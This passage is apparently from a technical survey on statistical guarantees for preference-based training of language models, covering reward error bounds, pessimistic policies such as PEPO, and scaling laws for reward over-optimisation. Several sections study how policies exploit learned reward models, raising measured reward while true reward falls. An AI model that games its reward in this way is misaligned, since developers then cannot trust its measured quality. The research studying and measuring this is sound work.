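Li and colleagues conclude that RLHF can learn policies that generalise from limited feedback. But their analysis includes no comparisons or reward model, so the feedback on each training prompt is complete. This setting is closer to training on tasks with checkable answers than to learning from human judgements.

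### From triples to reward error

Neither paper works out how many preference triples a policy needs. Li and colleagues assume no reward error. Tang and colleagues take the error $\varepsilon$ as given and say they derive no rule for the number of preference labels.

Adding a constant such as 0.3 to every score leaves the margins unchanged but can raise $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 0.3, so no number of comparisons can show that $\varepsilon$ is small.

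The constant cancels if we measure the policy's improvement in reward over the reference policy, instead of the reward itself. Suppose the prompts have the same distribution in both stages and the preference data contain pairs of independent responses from the reference policy. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality again bounds the error in the measured improvement, this time by $s\sqrt{\mathcal C(\pi)^2-1}$, where $s^2$ is the average variance of the reward error within a prompt.

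Comparisons do limit $s$, because the mean squared error of the margin between two independent responses is $2s^2$. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and all scores lie between $-B$ and $B$, the argument used for connectivity gives $s^2\le(\mathcal L_P(\hat r)-\mathcal L^*)/c_B$. The error in the improvement is therefore at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathcal C(\pi)^2-1}{c_B}\,\big(\mathcal L_P(\hat r)-\mathcal L^*\big)}.$$

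For the linear reward model trained on 10,000 triples, the complexity and confidence terms limited the excess risk to 0.115, assuming the class contains the true score. With $B=1$ and a coverage coefficient of 3, the error in the improvement is then at most 2.96. This bound is uninformative because the improvement can't exceed 2. The bound shrinks only as $n^{-1/4}$, so lowering it to 0.3 would take about 95 million triples.

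If the class doesn't contain the true score, the best fit depends on which response pairs are in the data. Ackermann and colleagues point out that standard RLHF may therefore fail to reach the best policy even with unlimited comparisons.

### Pessimism

A policy trained to account for uncertainty in the scores needs less coverage from the data. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proved this for linear rewards in 2023. They showed that a policy maximising the fitted reward can fail even though the fitted weights converge, while one maximising a pessimistic estimate of the reward succeeds if the data cover a good policy.

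The method starts from a set of weights that are all compatible with the data. Let $\hat w$ be the fitted weights, $w^*$ the true ones, and $\Sigma$ the average of $(\phi_w-\phi_l)(\phi_w-\phi_l)^\top$ over the list, where $\phi_w$ and $\phi_l$ are the features of the winner and the loser. With high probability,

$$(w^*-\hat w)^\top\Sigma\,(w^*-\hat w)\le\epsilon^2,$$

where $\epsilon$ shrinks roughly as the square root of the number of features divided by $n$. Let $u_\pi$ be the average features of a policy's responses minus those of a fixed baseline, so that constants cancel. The lowest value of the policy under any compatible weights is

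$$\hat w\cdot u_\pi-\epsilon\sqrt{u_\pi^\top\Sigma^{-1}u_\pi}.$$

The pessimistic policy maximises this quantity. Its true reward is at most $2\epsilon\sqrt{u^\top\Sigma^{-1}u}$ below that of any other policy, where $u$ is evaluated for the other policy. The data therefore need to cover only the good policy we hope to match. A poorly covered policy can't be chosen just because its reward was overestimated.

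For example, suppose responses in the data often differ in clarity but rarely in the number of citations, so that $\Sigma$ is diagonal with entries of 1 for clarity and 0.01 for citations. Let $\epsilon$ be 0.1. A policy that raises clarity by 1 has an estimated gain of 0.5 and a pessimistic gain of 0.4. A policy that adds one citation has an estimated gain of 0.9, but its penalty is 1.0, so its pessimistic gain is −0.1. The citation policy is therefore better under plain maximisation but worse under pessimism. If both estimates are correct, using pessimism loses 0.4 of reward.

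Barla and colleagues object that this kind of penalty offers little practical guidance for modern language models, whose features also change during training.

### Pessimism without a reward model

Barla and colleagues' method, PEPO, replaces the penalty with disagreement between policies. It splits the preference data into $L$ parts and trains a DPO-style policy on each. Each policy implies a reward for every response, equal to the policy's scaled log-ratio to the reference. A different constant offsets each policy's rewards on each prompt, so the method subtracts the policy's average over the responses to that prompt in the other parts of the data. It then gives each response the lowest of its $L$ rewards. A response therefore gains little if only one policy favours it, perhaps because of a single wrong label, as in the example with 1,001 comparisons.

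The guarantee is for the tabular setting, which has a finite number of prompts $|\mathcal X|$ and responses $|\mathcal A|$ and no shared parameters. If true rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, PEPO's objective falls short of any other policy's by at most the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathcal C^2\,e^{R_{\max}}\,|\mathcal X|\,|\mathcal A|^2\log(1/\alpha)}{n}},$$

ignoring further logarithms. Here $\mathcal C$ is the coverage coefficient of the other policy relative to the data. Guarantees for DPO depend instead on the largest coefficient of any policy. If three responses make up 50%, 49% and 1% of the data, $\mathcal C^2$ is 2 for a policy that always gives the first, but 100 for one that always gives the third. The bound for DPO then requires about 50 times as much data to compete with the first policy, even though the data cover that policy well.

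The theorem is still far from practical for language models. With 1,000 prompts, ten possible responses to each, $R_{\max}=1$ and $\mathcal C^2=2$, the expression falls below 1 only with more than 1.6 million triples. At 95% confidence, the theorem also requires 51 policies. The proof divides the labels for each pair evenly among these policies, so a pair with fewer than 51 labels contributes nothing, and nearly all pairs in real datasets have fewer than that.

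The experiments used ensembles of only two or three policies on the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. During training on UltraFeedback, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few epochs and then fell sharply, while PEPO's rose and levelled off. Stopping DPO at the lowest validation loss did not select its best checkpoint.

| Starting model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with a supervised term |
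|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

These are win rates at each method's best epoch. Larger ensembles did worse on two of the models because each policy learned from less data. The main experiments combined the policies one token at a time, which only approximates the sampling method in the theorem but is faster.

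### Scoring a policy with separate data

To measure over-optimisation, developers need a score that the policy was not trained to maximise. In 2022, Anthropic researchers split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, trained policies against one of the models and scored them with the other. The two scores agreed closely early in training but later diverged, with the second model giving lower scores. Across reward models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, larger models were more robust to over-optimisation.

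This test measures errors specific to one half of the data. It misses errors that both halves share, such as a bias towards long answers that all the judges have, so it probably understates the problem. The team acknowledged that the two models' failures might be correlated.

The team also tested whether the source of the comparisons matters. It trained one policy using about 44,000 comparisons from its original dataset, and another using the same number drawn evenly from the original data, data from rejection sampling (which keeps only the highest-scoring of several responses), and data from policies already trained with RLHF. The settings were otherwise the same, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture. This is good evidence that comparisons close to the policy's own responses are more useful, as the coverage coefficient implies.

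A reward model trained on all the data was 74% accurate on comparisons from the original dataset, 70% on those from rejection sampling and 67% on those from trained policies. The decline need not come from distribution shift, because good responses are also harder to tell apart.

### A stronger reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues avoided the cost of human judges by treating a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the true reward. It rose at first and later fell, while the measured reward kept rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward $R$ followed

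$$R=d\,(a-b\,d)\ \text{ for best-of-}N,\qquad R=d\,(a-b\log d)\ \text{ for reinforcement learning},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$N$ formula using data up to $N=1{,}000$, and it went on to predict results up to $N=60{,}000$. The peak is at $d=a/(2b)$, where the reward is $a^2/(4b)$. Halving $b$ therefore doubles the highest attainable reward and quadruples the KL divergence at which it occurs.

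More comparisons gave higher true rewards and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training for four passes over the data instead of one made no difference to the true reward, but using four times as much data improved it substantially.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not change the true reward at a given divergence, so it worked much like stopping early, but they warn that this finding may depend on their settings. Ackermann and colleagues found in 2025 that tuning the strength of the penalty improved PPO's final true reward, though not to the level reached with their retrained reward models. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that over-optimisation occurs with RLHF, DPO and selection among finished responses, and can begin before the end of the first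 pass through the data.

### How the peak grows with the number of comparisons

Gao's team found no clean formula for the effect of dataset size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, every response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation $\varsigma$, and a share $p$ of all responses is suitable for any given prompt. No policy that learns from $n$ comparisons and stays within a KL divergence of $k$ can gain more than

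$$\varsigma\sqrt{2\min\{k,\ \log(1+2pn)\}}.$$

With 300,000 comparisons and $p=1\%$, the logarithm is 8.7, so the limit is 4.2 standard deviations, and a larger KL divergence can't raise it. Doubling the number of comparisons increases the useful KL divergence by only about 0.69.

The true reward doesn't have to fall in this model. If each response's score is its expected true reward given the comparisons, a response that nobody compared gets the average score, and the policy's measured reward is correct on average. Over-optimisation then has to come from scores higher than the comparisons justify.

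Aouad and colleagues tested the formula using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and best-of-$N$ selection from up to 8,192 responses. For a 0.6-billion-parameter reward model trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log n}$ fitted the peak true reward with an $R^2$ of 0.992. A line in $\log n$ fitted almost as well (0.990), while lines in $\sqrt n$ (0.803) and $n$ (0.571) fitted much worse. When labels had no noise, the advantage of $\sqrt{\log n}$ over $\log n$ was clearer for larger reward models. With random Bradley-Terry labels, a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, the $R^2$ for $\sqrt{\log n}$ was about 0.95 to 0.96.

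The evidence that returns diminish quickly is strong, but the curve may reflect the variety of prompts as much as the number of comparisons. Every prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so datasets with more comparisons also had more prompts, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest. The experiments also used no human judges and did not train a policy.

### Bounds for checkable rewards

When a program can check answers, the reward shift disappears and much tighter guarantees are possible. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (July 2026) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model on new prompts in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The bounds are 9 to 51 percentage points above the starting model's accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the trained model's measured accuracy.

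A policy generates its own responses, so their distribution changes with the policy, which complicates a PAC-Bayes proof. The paper handles this by writing each response as a fixed function of the prompt, the model and random noise whose distribution doesn't depend on the model. The penalty then depends mainly on the size of the compressed update in bits. To keep this size small, the researchers trained a large update by reinforcement learning, trained a tiny one to imitate it, and rounded the tiny one's parameters to five levels. The tiny update kept 84% to 97% of the large one's accuracy.

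These guarantees also require a lot of data. For a 5,000-bit update, the penalty is about 7 percentage points with the 456,285 prompts in the mathematics dataset, but it would be about 47 points with 10,000. The guarantees apply only to new prompts from the training distribution. For a different distribution, the paper's bound requires a sample of labelled prompts from it.
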